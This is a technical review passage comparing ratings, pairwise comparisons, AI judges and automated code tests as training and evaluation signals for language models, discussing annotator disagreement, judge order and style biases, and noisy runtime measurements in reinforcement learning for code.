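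Recent Nvidia reward models combine scores and comparisons. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reads two answers, writes their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and then gives the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a reward model of the same design to train a language model. Reward models that write a critique first tend to be more accurate, but according to HelpSteer3-Preference they use more than 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones.

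Annotators' written reasons, which may contain information that neither a grade nor a choice records, have also become more useful. In 2024 Wang and colleagues found that models trained to write out the annotators' reasons scored lower on RewardBench (88.1) than models trained to name only the winner (90.0). *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) instead turned the reasons in HelpSteer3 into checklists and rewarded models when their reasoning matched them. Average accuracy across the paper's tests rose from 80.3% to 84.6% for the larger of two models.

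### When different people rate and compare

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had different crowd workers rate and compare the answers in the same 500 pairs, which avoided the problem of one person giving both judgments. Thirteen workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose between two answers, with ties allowed. The researchers combined three workers' judgments in each format and used the ratings to derive a preference for each pair. The two formats disagreed on about 60% of the pairs, and they disagreed at a similar rate when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge.

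Most of these disagreements were not reversals:

| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

People who use the same format also disagree often. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the combined choices of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. With the same half credit, the table shows 63.1% agreement between ratings and choices. Changing the format seems to have caused little more disagreement than changing the person. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because two combined judgments should agree more often than one person and a group. The format probably still has some effect, but it is much smaller than 60% suggests.

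The paper's abstract claims that people rate denser answers higher but prefer accurate ones when they compare. The evidence for this is poor, and the paper's main example shows the opposite. Both answers in that example were attempts to write a question that met a long list of rules. The workers who compared them preferred the longer answer, and one worker called the shorter answer "kind of boring". The workers who rated them gave the longer answer a lower score because it broke more of the rules. Across the whole dataset, preferred and rejected answers had the same average length of 49.5 words, and highly rated answers were not consistently longer.

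### Different precision or different qualities

Ratings and comparisons may disagree for either of two reasons. Both may measure the same quality with different amounts of error, in which case most disagreements should occur on near-ties and become rarer as more people judge each pair. Or the two formats may lead people to value different things, in which case adding judges would only make the disagreement clearer.

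Bansal and colleagues' ratings give some support to the first explanation. When both formats gave the same winner, the ratings differed by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.28 when they gave opposite winners. The reversed pairs were therefore slightly closer in quality, as near-ties would be.

Bansal and colleagues also collected a second set of ratings, in which workers saw both answers side by side but still scored each from 1 to 7. These ratings ordered the answers differently from the separate ratings on 58% of pairs. Both sets used numbers, so choosing a winner cannot explain the disagreement, which points to noise or to the effect of seeing the other answer. Repeating the original ratings with new workers would have shown how much of the disagreement was noise.

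The second explanation fits the workers' comments. People who compared answers tended to write about differences between them, while those who rated an answer wrote about whether it met the instructions. Wang and colleagues cite a comparable finding from survey research. In a 1985 study by Alwin and Krosnick, ratings and rankings gave similar overall preferences but captured different aspects of them.

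The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers to new prompts. When people compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the model trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time and the one trained on ratings won 39.2%. When people rated the answers separately, the model trained on ratings came out ahead by 0.7 points, which is well within the error for 553 prompts.

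The reversal was clearer with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. When both reward models were trained on pairs, the one trained on direct comparisons led by 47.3% to 45% when GPT-3.5 compared outputs, while the one trained on pairs derived from ratings led by 46% to 42% when it rated them. Random error would not favour whichever model's training format matched the evaluation. But GPT-3.5 also supplied the training labels, so the result may show only that each reward model learned GPT-3.5's tendencies in one format.

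Both explanations probably play a part. A developer can separate them by repeating each format with new people. If the original ratings disagree with comparisons no more often than with the new ratings, the formats differ only in precision.

### Carelessness and taste

Disagreement between annotators raises a similar problem, because it can come from mistakes or from real differences in what people want, and averaging the labels can hide those differences. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or errors, and as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

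In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotations from two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, whose creators had previously released only combined labels. The HelpSteer2 annotations included those for the pairs that Nvidia had left out because of high disagreement. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie.

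| Dataset | Judgment | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, all annotations | Stated preference | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, all annotations | Difference between two grades | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, all annotations | Stated preference | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, after filtering | Stated preference | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | Stated preference | 0.890 |

Before filtering, annotators agreed more in their stated preferences between HelpSteer2 answers than in the differences between their grades. This suggests that comparisons were more repeatable, although the two agreement figures come from different scales and possibly from slightly different sets of pairs.

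Zhang and colleagues call a pair "diverging" if annotators disagree about which answer is better and at least one annotator has more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
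| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preferences and not annotator error. Taste clearly matters for some requests, such as a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". But the researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. Two answers usually differ in length, so it is easy to attribute a disagreement to length even when an annotator has missed a mistake. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6.

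The *PreferRead* dataset in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) gives more direct evidence about carelessness because it uses mouse tracking to record how annotators read the prompt and the two answers. Annotators who reread text tended to agree more with others, but reading less of an answer was not associated with more disagreement. Long, looping reading paths were associated with disagreement, which could mean that people hesitate over close pairs. Skimming therefore does not seem to be the main cause of disagreement, at least in that dataset.

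Removing a few bad annotators is also unlikely to solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgments varied within a theme, relative to random answers. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but they ranged continuously from steady to erratic, with no separate group of careless people. Asking each person about the same pair twice would help to distinguish noise from different preferences. If someone's choice changes, the label is noisy, but if two people each repeat opposite choices, they probably want different things.

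Standard reward models do not distinguish well between pairs of answers that divide annotators and pairs on which they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 grades and measured the average gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair. The gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than for a tie. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose reward models that predict a range of opinions for each answer instead of a single score. These models were better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

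## AI judges: scoring one output or choosing between two

People often order items more accurately when they compare them than when they score them one at a time, but the reasons apply only partly to AI judges. A person's score drifts with whatever they judged before, but earlier outputs can't influence a language model that gets each output in a separate request. Developers can also measure a model's noise directly by asking it the same question 50 times.

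### Agreement with people

Pairwise comparison has done well in tests on video. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave video generators a picture and an instruction, such as a picture of an apple on a branch and the instruction to drop it, and tested whether the videos showed what would really happen. Fifteen trained annotators rated videos from 1 to 5 on reasoning, consistency over time and visual appeal. The researchers combined each video's three ratings into one score and derived about 6,000 pairs from 1,432 videos, counting near-equal scores as ties. AI judges then either scored each video on the same three qualities or saw two videos and chose a winner or a tie.

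| Judge | Agreement, comparing | Agreement, comparing, without ties | Agreement, scoring | Rank correlation of scores with people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.04% | 71.36% | 53.43% | 0.565 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 54.39% | 62.99% | 55.84% | 0.568 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 67.14% | 74.35% | 57.76% | 0.655 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without reasoning | 66.89% | 72.07% | 53.15% | 0.591 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 67.74% | 73.05% | 57.85% | 0.626 |
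| Same, with four frames per second | 66.90% | 72.30% | 57.83% | 0.644 |

Every judge except Gemini agreed with people more often when comparing two outputs than when scoring each one. The human pairs came from ratings, which should have favoured scoring if anything, so matching formats don't explain the result. Ties account for part of the gap. For the larger Qwen model with reasoning, excluding ties raised agreement when scoring to 67.63% and reduced the lead for comparing from 9.9 points to 5.4. The advantage also depended on the task. On videos that required exact text or data, the smaller Qwen model did slightly better when scoring, agreeing with people on 53.59% of pairs, compared with 52.45% when comparing.

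Comparisons were least reliable on near-ties. A judge's accuracy was 89.1% when the human scores differed by more than 1.5 points, but 47.5% when they differed by 0.5 or less. Comparisons also biased the ranking of the generators. People ranked Seedance 2.0 first, while the judge put two versions of Sora 2 at the top. The judge saw eight frames from each video, and Wu and colleagues suggest that Sora's longer clips fitted more events into those frames, which the judge wrongly counted as better reasoning. A different absolute method, in which a model answered specific questions about each video, matched the human ranking much more closely, with a correlation of 0.955 against 0.804 for the comparisons.

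Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, report a larger contrast for small judges. The judges had to distinguish sound reasoning from reasoning that a model had made up to justify an answer it already knew. All the solutions reached the correct answer, and a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled the quality of the reasoning. In the comparison format, each solution was compared with solutions that the same model had written after seeing the answer, and its value was the share of comparisons it won.

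| Judge | Accuracy, scoring | AUROC, comparing | Top-ranked solution is good, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.9% | 73.2% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 78.4% | 84.7% |

*AUROC* is the chance that a good solution gets a higher value than a bad one, so guessing would give 50%. Two of the three judges were close to 50% when they scored one solution at a time, but all three were clearly above it when they compared two.

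The table's columns measure different things, so they don't show how much comparing helped. Accuracy depends on where the judge draws the line between good and bad, while AUROC depends only on order. A judge that calls nearly every solution good could be near 50% accurate and still rank solutions well. The opponents also made the task easier, because solutions written with the answer in view tended to contain several flaws at once. Lin and colleagues found that comparing solutions with these deliberately poor references separated good from bad more widely than comparing ordinary solutions with each other, and produced fewer circular preferences. Their result supports comparison with a well-chosen reference more than comparison in general.

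### Finer scores from a judge's probabilities

Many tests of scoring follow the usual method of keeping only the integer that the judge writes, which discards most of what the model computed. Before writing each *token* (a word or piece of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every possible one. A judge that writes "3" as the most likely score has also given some probability to 1, 2, 4 and 5.

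Suppose that a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4. It gives answer B a 30% chance of a 2, a 60% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance of a 4. The most likely score is 3 for both, so they tie. Weighting each score by its probability gives:

- **A:** 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4
- **B:** 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.8

This average is the value that many randomly sampled scores would approach, but the judge has to read the answer only once. *TrustJudge* (2025) formalizes the argument that taking the most likely score gives the same number for different sets of probabilities. The average also loses some information, since putting all the probability on 3 and splitting it evenly between 2 and 4 both give an average of 3.

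Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using a judge's average score with using its most likely score. They tested four judges on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs of MT-Bench conversations on which the human judges were unanimous. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. On RewardBench, with a nine-point scale, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. The average chose the better answer in about 70% of those ties. A 99-point scale did not eliminate the ties, which rose to 20% for GPT-4o and fell to 24% for Llama.

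The researchers also tested comparisons. The table gives the better of two RewardBench accuracy results for each method, with and without a written explanation before the verdict. Both kinds of joint judgment use the model's probabilities and average over the two orders of the answers.

| Judge | Most likely score | Average score | Scoring both answers together | Choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
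| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 71.0% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 70.8% | 69.7% |

Choosing between two answers beat using the most likely score for all four judges, but it beat using the average score only for GPT-4o. So when choices beat whole-number scores in an experiment, finer scores may have provided the same gain. Wang and colleagues think small models do worse at choosing because using two answers at once takes more ability. But on MT-Bench, Mistral did better when it scored both answers together (80.4%) than separately (74.0%), so small judges can sometimes benefit from seeing both.

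Having a judge write an explanation before scoring can make its scores coarser again, because it then tends to put nearly all its probability on one score. Without the explanation, GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench were more than twice as spread out, and the average became more useful. Across 40 cases in which judges scored answers separately or together, averaged scores gave better results without the explanation in 30.

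No single scoring scale or judge is best in every case. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James et al., 2026) found that the best range of scores varied with the judge and the dataset, although probability-based scores usually did better than whole numbers. Its method combines the probabilities of several judges, weighting them differently for each example. Across 16 test settings, this raised the rank correlation by an average of 0.039 over the strongest single judge, with improvements in 12 of them.

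### Winners that change on repetition

A judge that must choose may name a winner even when it has no steady preference. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this by having two OpenAI models each compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times and score each answer 50 times, for 8,700 judgments in total. The pairs covered ten kinds of task, and both answers were usually good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The *flip rate* is the share of comparisons whose verdict differed from the most common one for that pair. It measures repeatability, not label flips, because the most common verdict can itself be wrong.

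| Result over 29 pairs | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two mean scores | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Average flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Pairs with a flip rate above 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Average flip rate with the least random setting | 2.8% | 7.9% |

Yagubyan concludes that forced choice amplifies differences that do not exist, because the score gaps were small and not statistically significant in aggregate (p = 0.83 and p = 0.13). This evidence is weaker than it seems. The test pools all 29 tasks, so the gaps can cancel out if one model's answers are better on half the tasks and the other model's are better on the rest.

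For a single task, the scores were more informative. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If two answers had the same true average, averaging 50 scores of each would produce a gap of only about 0.1 by chance. The observed gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 are larger, so the scores separated some of the pairs. When choosing between answers, the judges could also call a tie. A flip rate could therefore exceed 50%, as it did when the most common of the three verdicts won only 44% of the repetitions.

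The average flip rate was 2.9% on 14 of the 29 pairs and 23.6% on the other 15. These rates fit a mixture of clear and unclear cases, with the judges having a steady preference on about half the pairs and a weak one, or none, on many of the rest. A single verdict does not show whether the pair was clear or unclear.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority vote helps, but with diminishing returns. A single comparison matched the majority of all 50 comparisons about 87% of the time. Three votes raised this to 90%, and 11 votes to 95%. For the 15 less stable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 votes. Even a stable majority depends on the judge and its instructions. The two judges' majorities agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs, and rewording the instructions changed the majority in 5 of 20 cases.

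### Order effects and the swap test

Some unstable verdicts depend on which answer comes first. In 21 of the 29 pairs in Yagubyan's experiment, most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were for "A", the label for the first answer shown. Chance would rarely produce such an imbalance. However, Yagubyan also uses "A" for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, and acknowledges that a preference for the judge's own model family might explain part of the result.

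The *swap test* checks for order effects by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. If answer A wins both times, the developer keeps the verdict. If the judge picks the answer shown first both times, each answer wins once, so the developer records a tie or discards the pair.

A developer who can see the judge's probabilities can average them across the two orders instead. Suppose the judge gives A an 80% chance of winning when A comes first and a 40% chance when B comes first. The two verdicts alone would cancel out, but A's average chance is 60%, which shows a slight preference for A.

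Passing one swap test is weak evidence of a real difference. A judge that chooses by coin flip names the same answer in both orders half the time. Over six choices, three in each order, it would name the same answer every time in only about 3% of cases. The 3% figure assumes that the choices are independent. With randomness turned off, a judge mostly repeats itself, so six matching choices may be little more informative than two.

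Scoring one answer at a time avoids the effect of answer order, but the order of the score descriptions in the rubric can still affect the result. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a rubric with a description for each score works like a multiple-choice question. They tested six judges on 2,816 items from four datasets and moved each score description through every position in the list. With five positions, a judge without position bias would choose each one 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position (27.8%) over the last (16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

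When a judge scored several qualities in one request, moving a criterion to another place in the list also shifted its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Subtracting one score from another does not necessarily cancel these biases, because they can affect good and bad answers differently.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the order of the score descriptions changed which of four answers scored highest. They had AI judges score each answer ten times with the descriptions in a fixed order and ten times in balanced orders, and the top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias may explain only part of this. Ten scores from one order are mostly the same whole number, which leaves many answers tied, while averaging over different orders gives finer scores that can break those ties. GPT-OSS-120B had the least position bias, yet its top answer still changed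 on 21% to 38% of prompts.

Randomizing the order worked nearly as well as perfectly balancing it. Among judges that benefited, compared with the improvement in agreement with people from ten orderings, three gave about two thirds as much and five gave about 85%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

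### Irrelevant features

The swap test cannot remove a judge's preference for a feature of the answer itself, such as a confident tone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied how strongly such features affect scores and pairwise choices. They used four judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with more than 70 billion, and ran every comparison in both orders.

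The first test used pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, but one answer in each pair was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges had to assess only whether the answers followed the instructions, so the correct result was a tie.

| Judge | Ties when scoring | Ties when comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% |
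| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The comparison prompt allowed ties and included instructions to be objective and not be influenced by length. The judges still picked a winner more than 90% of the time, so a model can treat the task as a forced choice even when ties are allowed.

The second test used ordinary conversations from MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which answer each judge preferred, had another model add one of the three styles to the losing answer, and checked whether the preference changed. It changed in about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of cases with scores. The rates were similar for small and large judges:

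| Judge | Changed preferences, scoring | Changed preferences, comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that scoring is more robust. Their first test supports this well, because a program had checked that both answers followed the instructions. Their second test supports it less well, because it didn't establish that the rewritten answers were no better than the originals, and a wordier answer to an open question may be more helpful.

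Scores may also have resisted the irrelevant features because they were coarse. About nine in ten of these pairs tied, and a scale that coarse will hide a small effect of tone but may also hide a small improvement in quality. The paper describes scores weighted by probability, which would seldom be exactly equal, so the reported ties probably involved rounding. A fairer test of the two formats would add a small real improvement to some answers and an irrelevant change to others, then measure how often each format detected the improvement at a given rate of false alarms.

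### Scorers trained on pairs

Developers can also combine the formats by using comparisons to train a judge that later scores one answer at a time. Ordinary reward models already do this, but they return a number without a reason. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains judges to write a critique before the score. It has them score answers individually mainly to save computation. Comparing all pairs of 16 answers takes 120 judgments, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders, while scoring them takes 16.

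For each pair in the training data, the judge writes several critiques and scores for each answer, without seeing the two answers together. Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 8, 8, 7 and 6, and the rejected answer gets 7, 6, 5 and 4. In one version of the method, each score for the preferred answer earns a reward equal to the share of the rejected answer's scores that it beats. An 8 beats all four and earns 1, while the 6 beats two and earns 0.5. A score for the rejected answer earns more when more of the preferred answer's scores are above it. Training then makes the judge more likely to produce critiques and scores that earn higher rewards.

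After dropping pairs with a slight preference or none, Song and colleagues used about 21,000 human preferences from HelpSteer3-Preference to train judges that score one answer at a time. Across three tests, these judges beat earlier single-answer judges by an average of 2.8% and came close to the best judges that compare answers. A judge trained on comparisons can therefore do nearly as well without seeing both answers. However, as with ordinary reward models, training on pairs of answers to the same prompt does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

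That limitation matters more when a judge must decide whether an answer passes. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer contains a hallucination. For each labelled answer, a second model tried to write a similar answer to the same question that would get the opposite label. A third model checked each pair in both orders. The small judge then learned from both single answers and pairs, though it would later see only single answers.

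| Training | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Separate models for each, merged | 86.6 |
| Single answers and pairs together | 90.4 |

*Macro-F1* measures accuracy while giving the "yes" and "no" labels equal weight. Training on pairs alone barely helped, probably because pairs don't show where "no" ends and "yes" begins. Training on pairs and single answers together raised macro-F1 on all six criteria. The newly written answers also gave the judge more varied examples, which may explain some of the gain.

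How the pairs are constructed seems to matter. Prometheus 2 had earlier found that merging separately trained models worked better than training one model on both formats. Zangooei and colleagues attribute their different result to using matched pairs, in which the two answers differ mainly in whether they meet the criterion. In pairs collected separately, the answers may differ in many ways, so the label does not show which difference decided the choice.

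### When a forced choice reveals a difference

A forced choice reveals a difference when the outputs differ in the quality that the judge is meant to assess, and that difference is large enough for the judge to detect but too small for its scores to register. A forced choice manufactures a difference when the real one is smaller than the judge's noise, or when order, length or tone decides the verdict. Repeating the comparison in both orders separates some of these cases:

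| Verdicts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same answer wins repeatedly in both orders | A real difference or a stable bias |
| The same position wins in both orders | An order effect |
| The winner varies without regard to order | No difference that the judge can detect |

A developer needs pairs with known answers to tell whether a judge's preference reflects a real difference in quality or a stable bias. Some pairs should include one output with a small, deliberate flaw, and others should have equally good outputs that differ only in style. If the judge finds the flaws and doesn't consistently prefer one style in the equal pairs, the developer has good reason to trust its choices on similar outputs. If it does consistently prefer one style, repeating the comparisons will only make the wrong label look more certain.

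## Automated tests: ranking programs by noisy measurements

When an AI model writes a program, a developer can run it instead of asking a judge to evaluate it. This avoids judges' biases toward a confident tone or the answer shown first. But a pass-or-fail test is a coarse measure, and running times are noisy.

### Pass-or-fail tests

Suppose that three programs attempt the same task and a developer runs five tests on each.

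| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 4 |
| B | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| C | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | 3 |

A passes every test that B passes and one more, so A ranks above B. B and C both pass three tests, but they are unranked rather than tied because, of the two, only B passes test 3 and only C passes test 5. A and C are also unranked, because C passes a test that A fails. The results therefore form a partial order with only one relation, A above B.

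Counting passes would also rank A above C and tie B with C. Both results depend on how many tests the developer happened to write for each feature. If test 5 checks empty inputs and the developer adds two more tests like it, C passes five of seven and overtakes A, which still passes four. A stays above B no matter how many copies of any test the developer adds.

Reinforcement learning for code usually rewards a program only if it passes every test. A, B and C would then all get the same reward, so comparing them would give GRPO no training signal. The partial order could separate A from B, but A is still incorrect, and rewarding it could train the model to write nearly correct code instead of correct code.

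A test can also be too weak or wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that generate extra test inputs for a public collection of programming-contest tasks. They used the outputs shared by correct human solutions as the expected answers. On 257 problems, the average share of known wrong programs that passed every test fell from 8.3% to 2.1%. The share of correct programs that passed also fell, from almost 100% to 90%.

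Some of those correct programs had real bugs that the old tests had missed. Others failed because the new tests were unreasonable. On one problem, 15 of 17 correct programs failed, mainly because the new inputs took too long to process. Ranking programs by such a test can flip a label even though the test gives the same result every time. Chambon and colleagues therefore removed many of the new correctness tests on which more than 20% of correct human programs timed out, and dropped problems where too many correct programs still failed.

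### Why running times are noisy

If two programs are both correct, a developer may prefer the faster one, but a single timing can be misleading. Chambon and colleagues cite an earlier project, PIE, which found spurious speedups of 1.91 times on identical code. They describe a measured time as:

measured time = true time × (1 + proportional noise) + fixed noise

Proportional noise grows with the length of the run, for example when a busy processor slows everything by 5%. Fixed noise, such as a delay in starting the program, adds a similar number of milliseconds to short and long runs. Suppose program A takes 80 milliseconds and program B takes 100. A delay that adds 50 milliseconds to A's time would make B appear faster. If the programs took 800 and 1,000 milliseconds, the same delay would not change their order.

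The contest problems' original tests were short enough for such delays to matter. They took 0.088 seconds on average, and 95% took less than 0.145 seconds. Chambon and colleagues generated a second set of tests with larger inputs to make differences in speed easier to measure. These took 0.334 seconds on average, and 5% took more than 1.3 seconds. Half still took about 0.1 seconds or less, so a minority of slow tests accounted for much of the increase.

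Larger inputs don't help on every problem, because some tasks run quickly on any valid input. The researchers kept only problems where the middle half of the speed tests' running times spanned at least 30% of the median. This left 1,302 of 2,723 problems, 1,000 for training and 302 for testing.

### Ranking against human solutions, test by test

Each problem came with many correct human solutions, which gave the researchers a standard for speed. For each test, they placed the new program's time among the human times and recorded its percentile, where 0% is the fastest position and 100% the slowest. They then averaged the percentiles over all the tests. Here is a small example with four human solutions:

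| Test | Human times (seconds) | New program | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.11 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.90, 2.00 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.00, 1.50, 2.00, 6.00 | 1.80 | 50% |

The new program's average percentile is 25%, so a reward with a *top-30% gate* would accept it. This reward gives full credit to any correct program with an average of 30% or less and none to the rest.

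Percentiles limit the damage from one bad measurement. A typical problem had about 120 speed tests, so a long stall during one of them can move the average percentile by at most 0.8 points. If the tests take 0.334 seconds each, a five-second stall raises the average running time by about 12%. But percentiles discard the size of each difference. A program that is slightly faster on many small inputs can outrank one that is far faster on a few large inputs, even if only the large inputs matter to users.

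Chambon and colleagues screened 17 ways of ranking programs and chose the average percentile because it was stable and sensitive. When they repeated the measurements, a program's score changed by about 3 points, while strong and weak programs were 47 points apart on average. A program well inside the top 30% would therefore usually stay there, but one near the boundary could fall on either side by chance.

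This method still needs tests on which programs differ in speed. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 of the problems they had rejected because running times on them varied too little. After 5,000 training steps, 9.1% of its programs were correct and ranked in the fastest 30%, compared with 16.1% for a model trained on the selected problems. When the reward was for correctness only, using the rejected problems lowered this share much less, from 9.3% to 8.3%. The rejected problems were still usable for teaching correctness, but ranking programs on them probably rewarded noise.

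### Times measured under different conditions

The machine that runs the tests can matter more than the ranking method. Developers often test programs on the same machines that train the model, where other work competes for the processor. Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs 425 times on such machines, across 23 problems. The same program's best and worst percentiles differed by 41.2 points on average, nearly as large as the gap between strong and weak programs.

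The researchers then moved the tests to a remote service that ran each program in isolation. There, a program's average percentile had a standard deviation of about 2 points across reruns, compared with 11 on the training machines.

Isolation did not solve a second problem, which was that the service's speed changed over time. The researchers had timed the human solutions earlier and stored the results, while each new program got a fresh timing. Rankings based on the stored times had a correlation of only 0.54 with rankings in which the human solutions were timed again. To correct the stored times, the researchers reran human solutions to 33 problems about 20 times each and fitted a simple formula:

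current time = 0.63 × stored time + 0.053 seconds

After this correction, the rank correlation rose to 0.96. A human solution with a stored time of 1 second would now take about 0.68 seconds. A new program that takes 0.75 seconds therefore appears faster when compared with the stored time, but is actually slower. Replacing times with ranks does not fix this error. A slowdown cancels when it affects both programs, but here only the new program's time came from the faster service.

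The correction worked because the change affected the stored times in a regular way, but the differences between the training machines and the remote service were not regular. Chambon and colleagues used 36,660 pairs of measurements to try four kinds of formula for converting local times to remote times, and all four predicted worse than guessing the average. In a small check on three problems, programs had an average percentile of 44% when the service had timed both them and the human solutions, but between 87% and 91% when the researchers compared the programs' local times with stored remote times for the human solutions.

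The training system therefore never used local run times to measure speed. If the remote service repeatedly failed to return a result, the system could rerun the program locally to check whether it was correct. If the program passed a speed test locally, the system recorded the maximum time of 10 seconds. This could penalize a fast program, but it prevented a slow one from gaining a high rank by running on a different machine.

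GRPO partly protected training from changes in the service, because it compares programs written for the same prompt, and the service timed these at about the same time. But each program's reward depended on human times recorded earlier, so if the service suddenly slowed down, every program in a group could miss the top-30% gate. The group would then provide no information about which program was best.

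### How much ranking improved training

The main experiment used Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each version trained for 10,000 steps. The researchers then measured how many of its programs were correct and how many were also faster than at least half of the human solutions.

| Tests and reward used in training | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests, correctness only | 43.5% | 18.0% |
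| Better tests, correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Better tests, graded by average running time | 43.1% | 21.7% |
| Better tests, graded by percentile | 46.4–47.6% | 21.4–24.3% |
| Better tests, slowest tests removed, time limit on the rest | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Better tests, limit of 0.5 seconds per test | 47.3% | 29.4% |
| Better tests, per-test ranking with a top-30% gate | 46.2% | 31.3% |

The full method raised the share of fast, correct programs by 13.3 points, but ranking accounts for only a small part of this. Better tests alone added 2.6 points. A speed gate without ranking, such as the 0.5-second limit, added nearly 9 more. Replacing that gate with ranking and a top-30% gate added about 2 points. Chambon and colleagues estimate that the results of two single training runs must differ by about 2 points for the difference to be statistically significant, so this advantage is uncertain.

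Better tests probably contributed more than 2.6 points, because the speed gates also depended on them. Rewarding shorter running times on the original tests, which were too short to measure speed well, produced 18.0% or 18.9%, hardly better than rewarding correctness alone. No run in the table combined a speed gate with the original tests, so the contributions of tests and gates can't be fully separated.

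The measure of success could also have been biased towards ranking, because it too ranked programs against human solutions. The researchers checked this by evaluating the trained models in 60 ways, including time limits and different selections of tests. The model trained with the 0.5-second limit was within one point of the best score in 54 of them, and the ranking models with gates at the top 30% and top 50% were within one point in 52 and 58. Ranking and a well-chosen time limit therefore worked about equally well for this model.

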